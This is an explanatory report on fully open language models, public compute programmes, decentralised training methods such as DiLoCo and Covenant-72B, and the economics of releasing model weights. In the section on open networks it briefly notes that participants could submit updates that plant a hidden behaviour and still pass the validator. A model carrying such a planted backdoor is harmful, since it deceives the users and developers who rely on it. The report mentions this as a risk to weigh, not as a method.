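Volunteers trained BLOOM over three and a half months on Jean Zay, a national supercomputer near Paris, with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. In March 2022, the month training began, DeepMind published evidence that developers were making their models too big and training them on too little text, and that about 20 tokens per parameter was a better ratio. BLOOM had about 2 tokens per parameter, so by DeepMind's rule, the same compute would have produced a better model at a third of the size with three times the data.

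EleutherAI designed the Pythia models for research rather than practical use. It trained models of eight sizes on the same data in the same order and released 154 checkpoints for each. Stability AI donated the computing.

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, whose Alps machine has more than 10,000 GH200s, each roughly equivalent to an H100. Its training data covers more than 1,000 languages. To address one of the complaints about old web archives, the team checked whether each site's robots.txt file now barred AI crawlers and, if it did, removed the site's pages from earlier crawls as well.

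Marin, a project led from Stanford University, publishes its experiments while they are under way. Researchers post what they plan to test before running it, and failed experiments remain public. While training the 32-billion-parameter model, the team had to change part of its architecture mid-run because of sudden jumps in the prediction error. Anyone planning a similar run can read how they did it, whereas companies usually report only the design that worked.

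Ai2, founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen in 2014, has sustained its work on fully open models the longest. It released the first OLMo in early 2024, followed by a second generation. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the second generation was competitive with open-weight models of its size, such as Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The latest release, from November 30, 2026, is much smaller. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five models as a modern replacement for Pythia, whose largest model does no better than guessing on a common test of general knowledge. Pre-training the smallest takes about a day on eight chips, which is within reach of many university departments. The release includes 1,707 checkpoints. The largest model averages 56.5 on Ai2's tests, about the same as Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which trained on more than twice as many tokens. A trend line through the four smaller models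 predicted that score to within 0.3 points, so researchers can test an idea on the smaller models with some confidence that it will hold at the next size up.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 1,024 H100s over about 56 days.

Pre-training took most of that time, with 9.5 days on half the chips and then 35 days on all of them. The team followed it with mid-training, a short stage on better material. This stage used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question-answering, with some instructions and worked reasoning mixed in to prepare the model for later stages. The team ran it twice in parallel and merged the two results. A third stage, on another 100 billion tokens, extended the length of text the model could process at once from 8,192 tokens to about 65,000. Long texts are scarce on the web, so the team relied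 on its collection of academic PDFs, which contains 4.5 million documents of more than 32,000 tokens.

Post-training took nine days and used the three parts of the Dolci collection in turn: worked examples, pairs of answers, and problems for reinforcement learning. The team made a Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version, which replies directly. At the smaller size, they also made a version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, for researchers who want to study that step alone. After the first release, they continued the best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1 Think.

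Ai2 published the model and the data at the end of every stage, along with intermediate checkpoints, code and training logs. It also released the larger pools from which it selected data for pre-training, mid-training and the long-document stage, so that others can select different data.

The $2.75 million covers those 56 days, including hardware failures and some repeated runs in post-training, but leaves out the earlier research. In *Open by design*, Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. If that share held for Olmo 3, the whole project would have used about $15 million of computing.

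The scores below are from Ettinger and colleagues. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Gemma 3, from Google, are open-weight models.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 22.9 | 0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 39.0 | 9.7 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 88.3 | 24.8 | 9.0 |
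| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 26.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 45.0 | 27.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 74.6 | 70.2 |

Olmo scores higher than Qwen in mathematics and instruction following, but lower in programming, logic and knowledge. That is a good result for a model trained on about a sixth as many tokens. Gemma 3 and Apertus do not reason at length before answering, which explains much of their deficit in mathematics.

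Comparing base models, before any post-training, is fairer to Apertus. On mathematics, Olmo 3 scores 61.9, Marin 49.3 and Apertus 39.7. On code, Olmo scores 39.7, Marin 30.8 and Apertus 23.3. Marin scores slightly higher than Olmo on science questions. Alibaba has not released a base model for Qwen 3 32B, but the base model of its predecessor, Qwen 2.5, beats Olmo by about 3 points on mathematics and 9 on code. The best fully open base model at mathematics is LLM360's K2-V2, which scores 72.9 but has more than twice as many parameters as Olmo.

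All these rivals date from 2025 or earlier, and open-weight developers have since released newer models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training until June 2026, concedes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the models were "obviously far from the frontier in performance", even compared with others of their size.

### Public programmes that lend computing time

The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds most academic computer science. American researchers whose proposals are accepted get time on government supercomputers or credits from companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. The pilot started with about 3.8 exaFLOP/s (3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second), roughly equivalent to 5,000 H100s. Split equally among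 400 projects, that would give each about 110,000 chip-hours a year, half of what Google's engineers would have needed to reproduce the small Olmo on H100s.

Europe has more hardware. EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating countries, co-owns supercomputers including LUMI and Germany's JUPITER, which opened in 2025 with about 24,000 GH200 chips. By October 2025 it had also selected 19 "AI factories", centres that offer access to these machines and technical help, mainly to start-ups and small companies. Small projects can get up to 50,000 chip-hours through a fast application, while larger ones compete for time. In 2024 the Latvian company Tilde won 2 million chip-hours on LUMI, which it used to train TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages that commercial developers tend to neglect.

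A third kind of support pays for one institution's cluster instead of dividing computing time among many applicants. In August 2025, Ai2 won $75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia to build open models for science over five years (Ai2, 2025). The cluster began operating near Austin, Texas, in May 2026. Ai2 did not say how many chips the cluster has.

None of this computing comes close to what a frontier lab uses. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is 350 million H100-hours at the efficiency assumed earlier for Inkling. The table shows how long each group of machines would take to complete the same run if it did nothing else.

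| Machines | Approximate size (H100-equivalents) | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fleet, December 2025 | 1.74 million | 8 days |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 20 months |
| Alps | 10,750 | 3.7 years |
| US pilot at launch | 5,000 | 8 years |
| The cluster that trained Olmo 3 | 1,024 | 39 years |

In practice the public machines would take far longer, because climate scientists, physicists and many others share them. OpenAI also uses most of its fleet for things other than a single training run, but it can set aside a large part of the fleet for months, which no applicant to a public programme can do. Even if Ai2 spent its whole $152 million award on renting H100s at $2.20 an hour, it could pay for almost nine runs like Inkling's but only a fifth of one like Grok 4's.

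### Do these projects spread capability or knowledge?

The argument that fully open models help more teams build their own starts with savings. If experiments can take more than four-fifths of a project's compute, a team that copies a published recipe avoids most of the expense. Google's reproduction shows that Ai2's instructions are complete enough to follow, even on different hardware. The software is also improving. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes free training code that Ai2 designed for mixture-of-experts models of up to about a trillion parameters, the range of today's largest open-weight models. Switzerland, a country of nine million people, has already completed a training run more than half the size of Inkling's.

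The gap in training compute between companies and public or donated projects has also widened by only about half since BLOOM, while both sides have come to use far more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 54 times as much compute as BLOOM, which was trained in the same year. Grok 4 used about 80 times as much as Apertus, which came out two months later.

Even so, an 80-fold gap leaves these projects well short of the frontier, and the knowledge they publish does little to close it, because frontier labs can read it too while keeping their own discoveries secret. Google, for example, used Olmo 3 to check the training software it offers to cloud customers. Open projects also depend on stronger models made by others. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models*, Ai2 distilled the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 from a mixture of leading open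 and closed models. Outsiders can therefore copy the recipe only if someone else supplies those models or their answers. Post-training has become more elaborate since then, and Lambert describes fully open recipes for it in his farewell post as "about as far behind as they ever have been" and getting worse.

The stronger argument for these projects is that they spread knowledge. Lambert calls Ai2's best work "research infrastructure" and reports meeting many graduate students who build on Olmo. Ai2 lists what outsiders have discovered using its releases, including unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. Such research needs a model with a complete record that is good enough to be interesting, but for many questions the model can be small. Knowledge also matters for capability at this scale. Apertus used nearly six times as much compute as Olmo 3, yet its base model was much weaker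 at mathematics and code. The gap is partly due to different aims, since the Swiss team wanted to cover many languages and respect website owners' objections. But it also suggests that a public body can get much more out of a large computer by learning from others' experiments.

On the evidence so far, fully open projects let a capable university group or a small state build a useful medium-sized model and understand it thoroughly, but they have not turned any newcomer into a frontier developer.

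### Funding in late 2026

Of these projects, Ai2 has the most money for training new models, but its direction is uncertain. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 and soon joined Microsoft's superintelligence team, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led the Olmo project, and two other senior colleagues. The chair of Ai2's board, Bill Hilf, told the Seattle technology news site GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary". He said the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of charitable money.

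Ai2 had full funding for its 2026 programmes. Unnamed people told GeekWire that after 2026 Ai2's main backer, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Paul Allen's instructions, will replace general annual support with grants for specific proposals and will favour practical applications over building models. A foundation spokesperson said its strategies were still under development. The $152 million from the NSF and Nvidia continues regardless, but it would cover less than two days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

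The other projects have narrower support. The Swiss universities' governing board has committed funds to the initiative behind Apertus through 2028, and Alps is already available. Marin depends on Google's willingness to lend chips. In the United States, the NSF asked in 2025 for bids to run a permanent version of the national resource, offering up to $35 million over five years, which is enough to manage a programme but not to buy many chips.

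New money for Ai2 is also going towards applications. Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* that Google is giving it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting the climate up to 50 years ahead. That is nearly twice what the final training run of the largest Olmo 3 cost. Ai2 still plans another generation of Olmo, and Wiggers describes the new training code as one of its core systems.

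## Training one model on pooled computers across the internet

The fully open models described so far were trained on large computers that a state, a company or a donor provided. Several start-ups are trying to do without such a provider by connecting machines from many owners over the internet and training a single model on all of them. If this worked at a large enough scale, people who could never afford a cluster on their own could assemble one together.

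### Why training usually happens in one place

At each step of training, the model processes a batch of text, and the software calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing which way to adjust each parameter to predict that text better. To spread the work, developers give every machine a copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The machines then average their gradients before any of them starts the next step, so each has to exchange an update as large as the model.

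Take a model with 10 billion parameters. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, one update is 20 gigabytes, or 160 billion bits. Sending it at 100 megabits a second takes

160 × 10⁹ ÷ (100 × 10⁶) = 1,600 seconds

or about 27 minutes. A machine with eight H100s needs only about 23 seconds to compute a step for a model of this size, so it would sit idle more than 98% of the time. Connections inside a data centre can carry up to 800 gigabits a second, according to Prime Intellect, one of the start-ups. At that speed the transfer takes a fifth of a second.

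The problem gets worse as models get larger. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home connections in this way would take 5,000 years.

Ordinary training software is also designed for hardware that rarely changes. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora*. Meta could swap in spare chips and restart from a saved copy, but machines on a volunteer network leave every few minutes, so the same software would make little progress between restarts.

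### Letting each site train alone

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method that needs far less communication, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"). Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe rounds of training that work as follows:

1. All k sites start round t with the same weights, θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, and each has its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps with an ordinary optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Site i ends with weights θᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾.
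3. Each site sends the difference between its starting and final weights, and the system averages these differences: Δ⁽ᵗ⁾ = (1/k) Σᵢ (θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ − θᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾).
4. A second, "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the shared model: θ⁽ᵗ⁾ = OuterOpt(θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, Δ⁽ᵗ⁾). All sites continue from the result.

The simplest outer optimiser subtracts Δ, which gives the plain average of the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so the shared model moves faster when successive rounds push it in the same direction.

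With H = 500, the 10-billion-parameter model needs one 1,600-second transfer every 500 steps, or 3.2 seconds per step. Each machine computes for a little over three hours and then sends for 27 minutes, so it is busy about 88% of the time instead of less than 2%. (This leaves out the time to receive the shared result, which depends on how the network collects it.)

Copies of the model drift in different directions when they train apart for so long, but this did not ruin the model in the original tests. With eight sites and a model of 150 million parameters, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for conventional training with the same amount of compute. (Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.) Raising H from 50 to 1,000 made it only 2.9% worse. But this was a tiny model, and adding sites makes training less efficient. Epoch AI infers from the experiments in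 *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one site to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, training across 10,000 sites, which nobody has tried, would need about six times the compute of a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

### Compressing the updates

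Sites can also send less each time. They can round each number to fewer bits, or send only the largest changes. SparseLoCo, the method behind the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B, combines both with DiLoCo. As Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain, each participant divides its update into chunks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each chunk. Every number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the average cost per parameter is

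64 × (2 + 12) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits

or about 1/146 of the usual 32. The participant keeps whatever it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's update, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually gets through.

At this rate the 20-gigabyte update shrinks to about 270 megabytes, which takes 22 seconds to send at 100 megabits a second. Each participant must also download everyone else's updates, which with 20 participants total about 5 gigabytes and take seven minutes on the same connection.

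Compression does not help someone whose machine is too small for the model. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require every participant to hold a complete copy, and for Covenant-72B each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, says renting these costs about $50 an hour and objects that "almost no one can join". Cruz works for a competitor, Macrocosmos, which splits the model so that each machine holds only a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next. The start-up Pluralis does the same. These results are normally hundreds of megabits or more for each small batch, so both companies had to design models whose layers exchange less data. Pluralis cut the traffic about a hundredfold and Macrocosmos 64-fold. Splitting becomes relatively easier as models grow, because widening a model increases computation faster than traffic between layers.

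### When strangers join

A network that admits anyone gets machines of very different speeds, some of which leave without warning. In the Pluralis-8B run that Avraham and colleagues describe, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. Coordinating programs send more work to the faster machines and skip any that stop responding. A new machine starts with out-of-date weights that would make the average worse, so it only receives updates for its first 400 steps. It then trains on real data for another 100 steps before its work counts. A machine that fails two of its last three attempts at averaging removes itself from the run. In tests on a smaller model, training still worked when machines differed tenfold in speed, and it got worse only when fewer than about 85% of them took part in the averaging.

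Participants rewarded for computing may also cheat by sending noise or copying another participant's update, or they may try to wreck the model. When Macrocosmos first opened its network to the public in June 2025, overload and attacks brought it down almost immediately.

Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet to choose which participants' updates went into the model. A program called the validator tests an update by measuring the model's prediction error on a small amount of text before and after applying it. To catch copying, the validator compares the improvement on the data it assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data. Anyone who trained on the assigned data should do better there, and a participant who does better on the other data gets a negative score. The validator runs these tests on only some participants in each round, but keeps a running ranking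 of all of them. It also scales the updates so that no single one can dominate the average. Each round, up to 20 of the best-scoring updates go into the model. Participants earn cryptocurrency through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for supplying computing. On average, about 24 participants were active at a time and 17 had their updates accepted.

This gives participants a reason to do honest work, but it measures only prediction error. An update that improved ordinary predictions and also planted a hidden behaviour could pass. A company's own training run also faces this danger, but the company can at least control who takes part.

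### The runs so far

The compute figures below come from the 6 × N × D rule.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Who supplied the machines | Compute (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants, with up to 112 H100s at 14 nodes | 0.6 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with eight B200s; at least 70 took part | 4.8 |
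| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Anyone; 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, plus Pluralis's own | 0.3 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | Macrocosmos, which rented 48 A100s in five US data centres | 0.007 |

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 showed that the basic method works for a model of useful size. Its sites computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes synchronising. Epoch AI rates the model as roughly equal to a small Chinese coding model that used a similar amount of compute, which suggests that distributing the work reduced its quality only moderately. Consilience, which Nous Research trained on its Psyche network, used more compute but performed worse. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

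Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed run by compute as of late 2026. Participants spent only 70 seconds exchanging updates for every 20 minutes of computing. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly ahead of Meta's Llama 2 70B (65.6%), a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens in a conventional cluster. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 84.3%. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) writes that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but calls it "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

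Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos trained it on only a thousandth as many tokens and stopped after two days to save money. The run tested the system and did not produce a usable model, and one company chose and paid for all the machines. Pluralis-8B is smaller, but it and an earlier 7.5-billion-parameter run come closest to the idea of ordinary people training a model together. Pluralis reports that the earlier run used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards. Pluralis-8B still depended on Pluralis, which decided who could join and let only its own, more reliable machines do the averaging.

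Prime Intellect has since moved to later stages of training. INTELLECT-2 applied reinforcement learning to an existing 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, and more than 800 machines contributed. This kind of training is easier to distribute because most of the work is generating trial answers. A machine can do that with weights a few steps out of date, and it sends back text instead of gradients. The company ran INTELLECT-3, a larger reinforcement-learning project, on centralised hardware instead.

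Not all of these systems would lead to open weights, either. Covenant's developers released their model's weights under a permissive licence, but Pluralis wants to keep its weights closed in the long run. No participant would ever hold the complete model, and the company is developing ways to stop anyone from extracting it, so that the people who contributed computing can share the profits. Such a model would have many owners, but outsiders could not download it, just as they cannot download ChatGPT.

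### How far behind the frontier

Covenant-72B used slightly more compute than BLOOM did in 2022 and less than half as much as the largest Olmo 3 model. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier runs has been growing fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use closer to 10,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

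Bandwidth probably won't be what limits the size of distributed runs. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no basic technical obstacle remains, and Epoch AI, which has no network to promote, largely agrees. Epoch calculates that with the stronger compression now available, INTELLECT-1's participants could have trained a model eight times as large, using about 64 times the compute. Some engineering problems remain. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, for instance, reports that DiLoCo's synchronisation still uses a lot of bandwidth and can be held up by slow machines, though it proposes a remedy.

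Finding enough computers is harder. Epoch AI found that the compute used in distributed training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, which, if sustained, would close the gap with the frontier in about five and a half years. It doubts that this growth can last and uses two earlier networks to estimate how large such projects might become. Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A network of that size could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4 took and twice as much as Inkling. Bitcoin miners have spent some $30 billion on equipment, enough to buy an AI site capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run, six times the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI concludes that distributed projects could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

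Recent runs suggest that even this may be too optimistic. Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report appeared 15 months earlier. Compute for frontier runs was growing at roughly the same rate, so the gap hardly narrowed. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a far bigger model on the same network, which had just been through a governance crisis.

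Distributed training isn't cheap, either. Based on the reported batch sizes and times, Covenant-72B would have taken about 80 days to train. If its 24 or so active participants each paid $50 an hour, the run cost about $2.3 million, nearly as much as the final run of Olmo 3, which used more than twice the compute. Some participants probably paid less or already owned their chips. Using machines that would otherwise stand idle could lower the cost, and Cruz hopes to use older chips and discounted cloud machines that their owners can reclaim. But Pluralis-8B got only 63% as much training from each unit of computing power as a conventional cluster would have, and Orion-100B ran at about 65% of the speed of machines in one place.

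The comparison with Bitcoin also makes distributed training look easier to fund than it is. Bitcoin miners receive coins as they work, whereas a trained model earns money only if people later pay to use it. Tokens like Bittensor's can pay participants before the model earns anything, but only while investors expect the network to become valuable. A network would need to raise tens of billions of dollars this way to match a frontier lab, and would still have to pay for the experiments before the final training run. Distributed training looks more promising for groups that already have some good hardware, such as several universities or national computing centres that want to train a larger model than any of them could alone.

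### Large companies can use it too

Large companies have a reason to spread out their own training, because it is hard to find five gigawatts of power in one place, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

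Companies have already tested parts of this approach. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed of a single site. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed.

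Google's method lets sites train without waiting for one another. A central program updates the shared model once a minimum number of sites have reported, and a site that fails catches up later. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates a system of 2.4 million chips, each of which fails about once a year. Conventional training that can continue without its broken chips used 40% of the system's capacity for useful work, and dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86%. Google can also combine older and newer chips in one run. Miller (2026), in *Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute Across An Entire Data Center*, expects such networks to supplement the largest clusters but not replace them.

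Advances in low-communication training may concentrate AI capability more than they spread it. A company with a dozen data centres and fast private links between them can use every published improvement, and it doesn't have to check strangers' work or persuade them to keep contributing.

### A harder target for regulators

Governments can oversee the most capable models through the large data centres that train them. These data centres are easy to find and belong to a few companies, which makes them "an attractive lever for AI governance", according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Training across many sites makes this oversight harder, whether one company owns the sites or thousands of people do.

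A company that splits a training run among several large data centres is still a known organisation with staff, contracts and electricity bills. Monitoring becomes harder if it can use smaller sites and ordinary connections, as Google's experiment suggests, but a regulator can still ask the company what it trained. An open network may have nobody to question, and its participants may live in dozens of countries. Epoch AI therefore argues that regulators cannot use large data centres to control models small enough for such a network to train.

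That limit is currently low, because anyone who wants a model much better than Covenant-72B can download one. Today's networks also have central points that a government could target. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through a storage service run by Cloudflare, an American company, and everyone on the network could see the location. Pluralis admitted every machine through a single gatekeeper, though it says it wants to remove the need for central coordination. If a network did that and also reached the size of Folding@home, strangers could train a model on the scale of GPT-4, and a regulator would have no single company or data centre to inspect.

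## Why companies release model weights, and why they stop

Companies, not volunteers or public laboratories, make the most capable downloadable models. Moonshot, Alibaba, Meta and others spend large sums on training and then publish the weights, usually because they expect a free model to help them profit from selling something else. When that expectation changes, they can add conditions to the next model or withhold its weights.

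### Earning money from something else

Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Cheap AI helps it build better apps, and a good free model limits what OpenAI or Google can charge for theirs. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that releasing Llama did not reduce Meta's revenue, though it would for a company that sold access to its models (Fortune, 2025). He also wrote that summer that Apple's rules for phone apps had long constrained Meta's products, and that he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way.

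Nvidia sells the chips that run other people's models. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so Nvidia gains if many smaller customers run AI themselves instead of buying it from a few large labs. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models along with much of their training data, and it is paying for about half of Ai2's new programme. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Zuckerberg both argue publicly that open weights speed up innovation by giving more people access, according to Egypt Independent.

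Thinking Machines Lab launched a fine-tuning service called Tinker in October 2025. Customers write the code for a training run on their own computers, the lab runs it on its chips, and the customers can download the result. At first, Tinker worked only with other companies' models, such as Qwen and Llama. The lab can now offer its own model, Inkling, and customers have less to fear from a price rise because they can take the weights elsewhere. But Inkling's permissive licence also lets any cloud company sell the same service, so the lab has to offer a better or cheaper one.

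Alibaba does something similar on a larger scale. It gives away many of its Qwen models and charges businesses to run them on Alibaba Cloud. Other developers who alter Qwen models are possible customers, and they had published more than 150,000 altered versions by August 2026, according to the latest revision of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

### Reaching foreign users with few chips

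American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, so a popular Chinese model can easily attract more users than its developer can serve. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Later that month Moonshot released the weights, a 1.56-terabyte download according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and other companies could then run the model on their own chips.

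Moonshot wants a share of what those companies earn. Reuters reported that the company was seeking up to 30% of revenue in some agreements, according to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens. A host that charged the same and paid the full 30% would send Moonshot $4.50 per million output tokens, and Moonshot would not have to supply any computing.

Open weights also help attract customers who would not send their data to a company in Beijing. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the American coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work.

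DeepSeek is under less pressure to earn money from its models because it grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its early research. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that publishing earns respect and attracts talented staff. He also said he was more troubled by the shortage of advanced chips than by money.

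The Chinese and US governments both encourage open release. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promotes open-source AI. In a China Daily interview that BCCCI reposted, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that China's willingness to share models and technical advances could speed up progress worldwide. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models. In August 2026, Zuckerberg urged Washington to help American open models become the best in the world and opposed restrictions on foreign ones, according to Fortune (2026). Companies can also use such policies to present a commercial decision as a patriotic one, so it is hard to tell how much the policies change what companies do.

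### When openness pays: a formal model

A company that sells access to its model has a harder decision than Meta did in 2024, because openness can help its competitors. Xu and colleagues analyse this decision with a model of three businesses. The incumbent is a developer already in the market. The deployer adapts the incumbent's AI model into a product for users. The entrant is a second developer that arrives later. They move in this order:

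1. The incumbent chooses a fee, w₁, which can be high or low, and a level of openness, η₁, between 0 and a maximum. Openness covers anything that makes the AI model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and licence terms.
2. The deployer chooses how much effort, Q₁, to put into adapting it. More effort makes a better product, which people use more.
3. The entrant offers a rival AI model at the low fee. The deployer stays or switches, and again chooses how much effort to make.

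In the first period, adapting the incumbent's model costs the deployer cQ₁² / (1 + η₁), where c is a constant. If the deployer earns θ for each unit of use, its most profitable effort is

Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) / 2c

Greater openness and a lower fee therefore both lead to more use. In the second period, the deployer's experience with the incumbent's model makes it cheaper to stay. It divides the cost by 1 + kQ₁, where k measures how much the deployer learns from use. But the tools and technical details that the incumbent published also make it easier to adapt the rival's model, and they divide that cost by 1 + η₁. The incumbent must match the entrant's low fee, and both choose maximum openness because there is no later period to worry about. Everything else cancels out, so the deployer stays only if

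kQ₁ ≥ η₁

Substituting Q₁ gives the greatest openness at which the incumbent can keep its customer:

η₁ = k(θ − w₁) / (2c − k(θ − w₁))

The incumbent then compares the profits from three strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table applies their formulas to values from one of their illustrations: θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5.

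| Learning, k | Strategy | First fee | First-period openness | Deployer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.192 | Harvest | High | 1.5 | Switches |
| 0.192 to 0.237 | Defend | High | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | Stays |
| 0.237 to 0.267 | Dominate | Low | 1.14, rising towards 1.5 | Stays |

The incumbent's openness falls and then rises as the deployer's learning ties it more strongly to one model. When this learning is weak, the incumbent expects to lose the deployer anyway, so it opens everything to encourage use and charges a high fee while it can. When the learning is somewhat stronger, the deployer becomes worth keeping, and the incumbent restricts openness to make switching harder. When the learning is stronger still, the incumbent cuts the fee so that the deployer builds up a lot of experience. The incumbent can then open up again without losing the deployer.

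Forcing the incumbent to open everything can backfire. A company following the Dominate strategy could no longer keep its customer, so it would raise its fee, and the deployer might adapt and use the model less. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. In the illustration, the requirement reduces total welfare only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, and increases it when k is between 0.192 and 0.257. A subsidy for the deployer can also backfire, because in some cases the incumbent raises its fee by more than the subsidy and becomes less open.

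These results rest on strong assumptions. The two AI models are equally capable, so the formal model cannot explain why the labs with the best models keep them closed. The deployer considers only its current profit, and what it learns about one AI model does not help it with the other. When Xu and colleagues relax this last assumption, the trap can disappear.

In theory, the deployer also pays the incumbent developer's fee, however open the AI model is. In practice, anyone with the weights can run them or pay a cheaper host, so a developer that opens its model fully can lose its fee as well as future customers. This risk helps explain why Moonshot and Meta have put revenue limits in their licences.

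### Changes of course at Meta

Meta's record shows how quickly a large supplier can change its policy.

| Date | Meta's model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to April 2025 | Llama 2 to Llama 4 | Downloadable |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters | Downloadable |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at launch |
| October 12, 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
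| October 15, 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Downloadable, with conditions |

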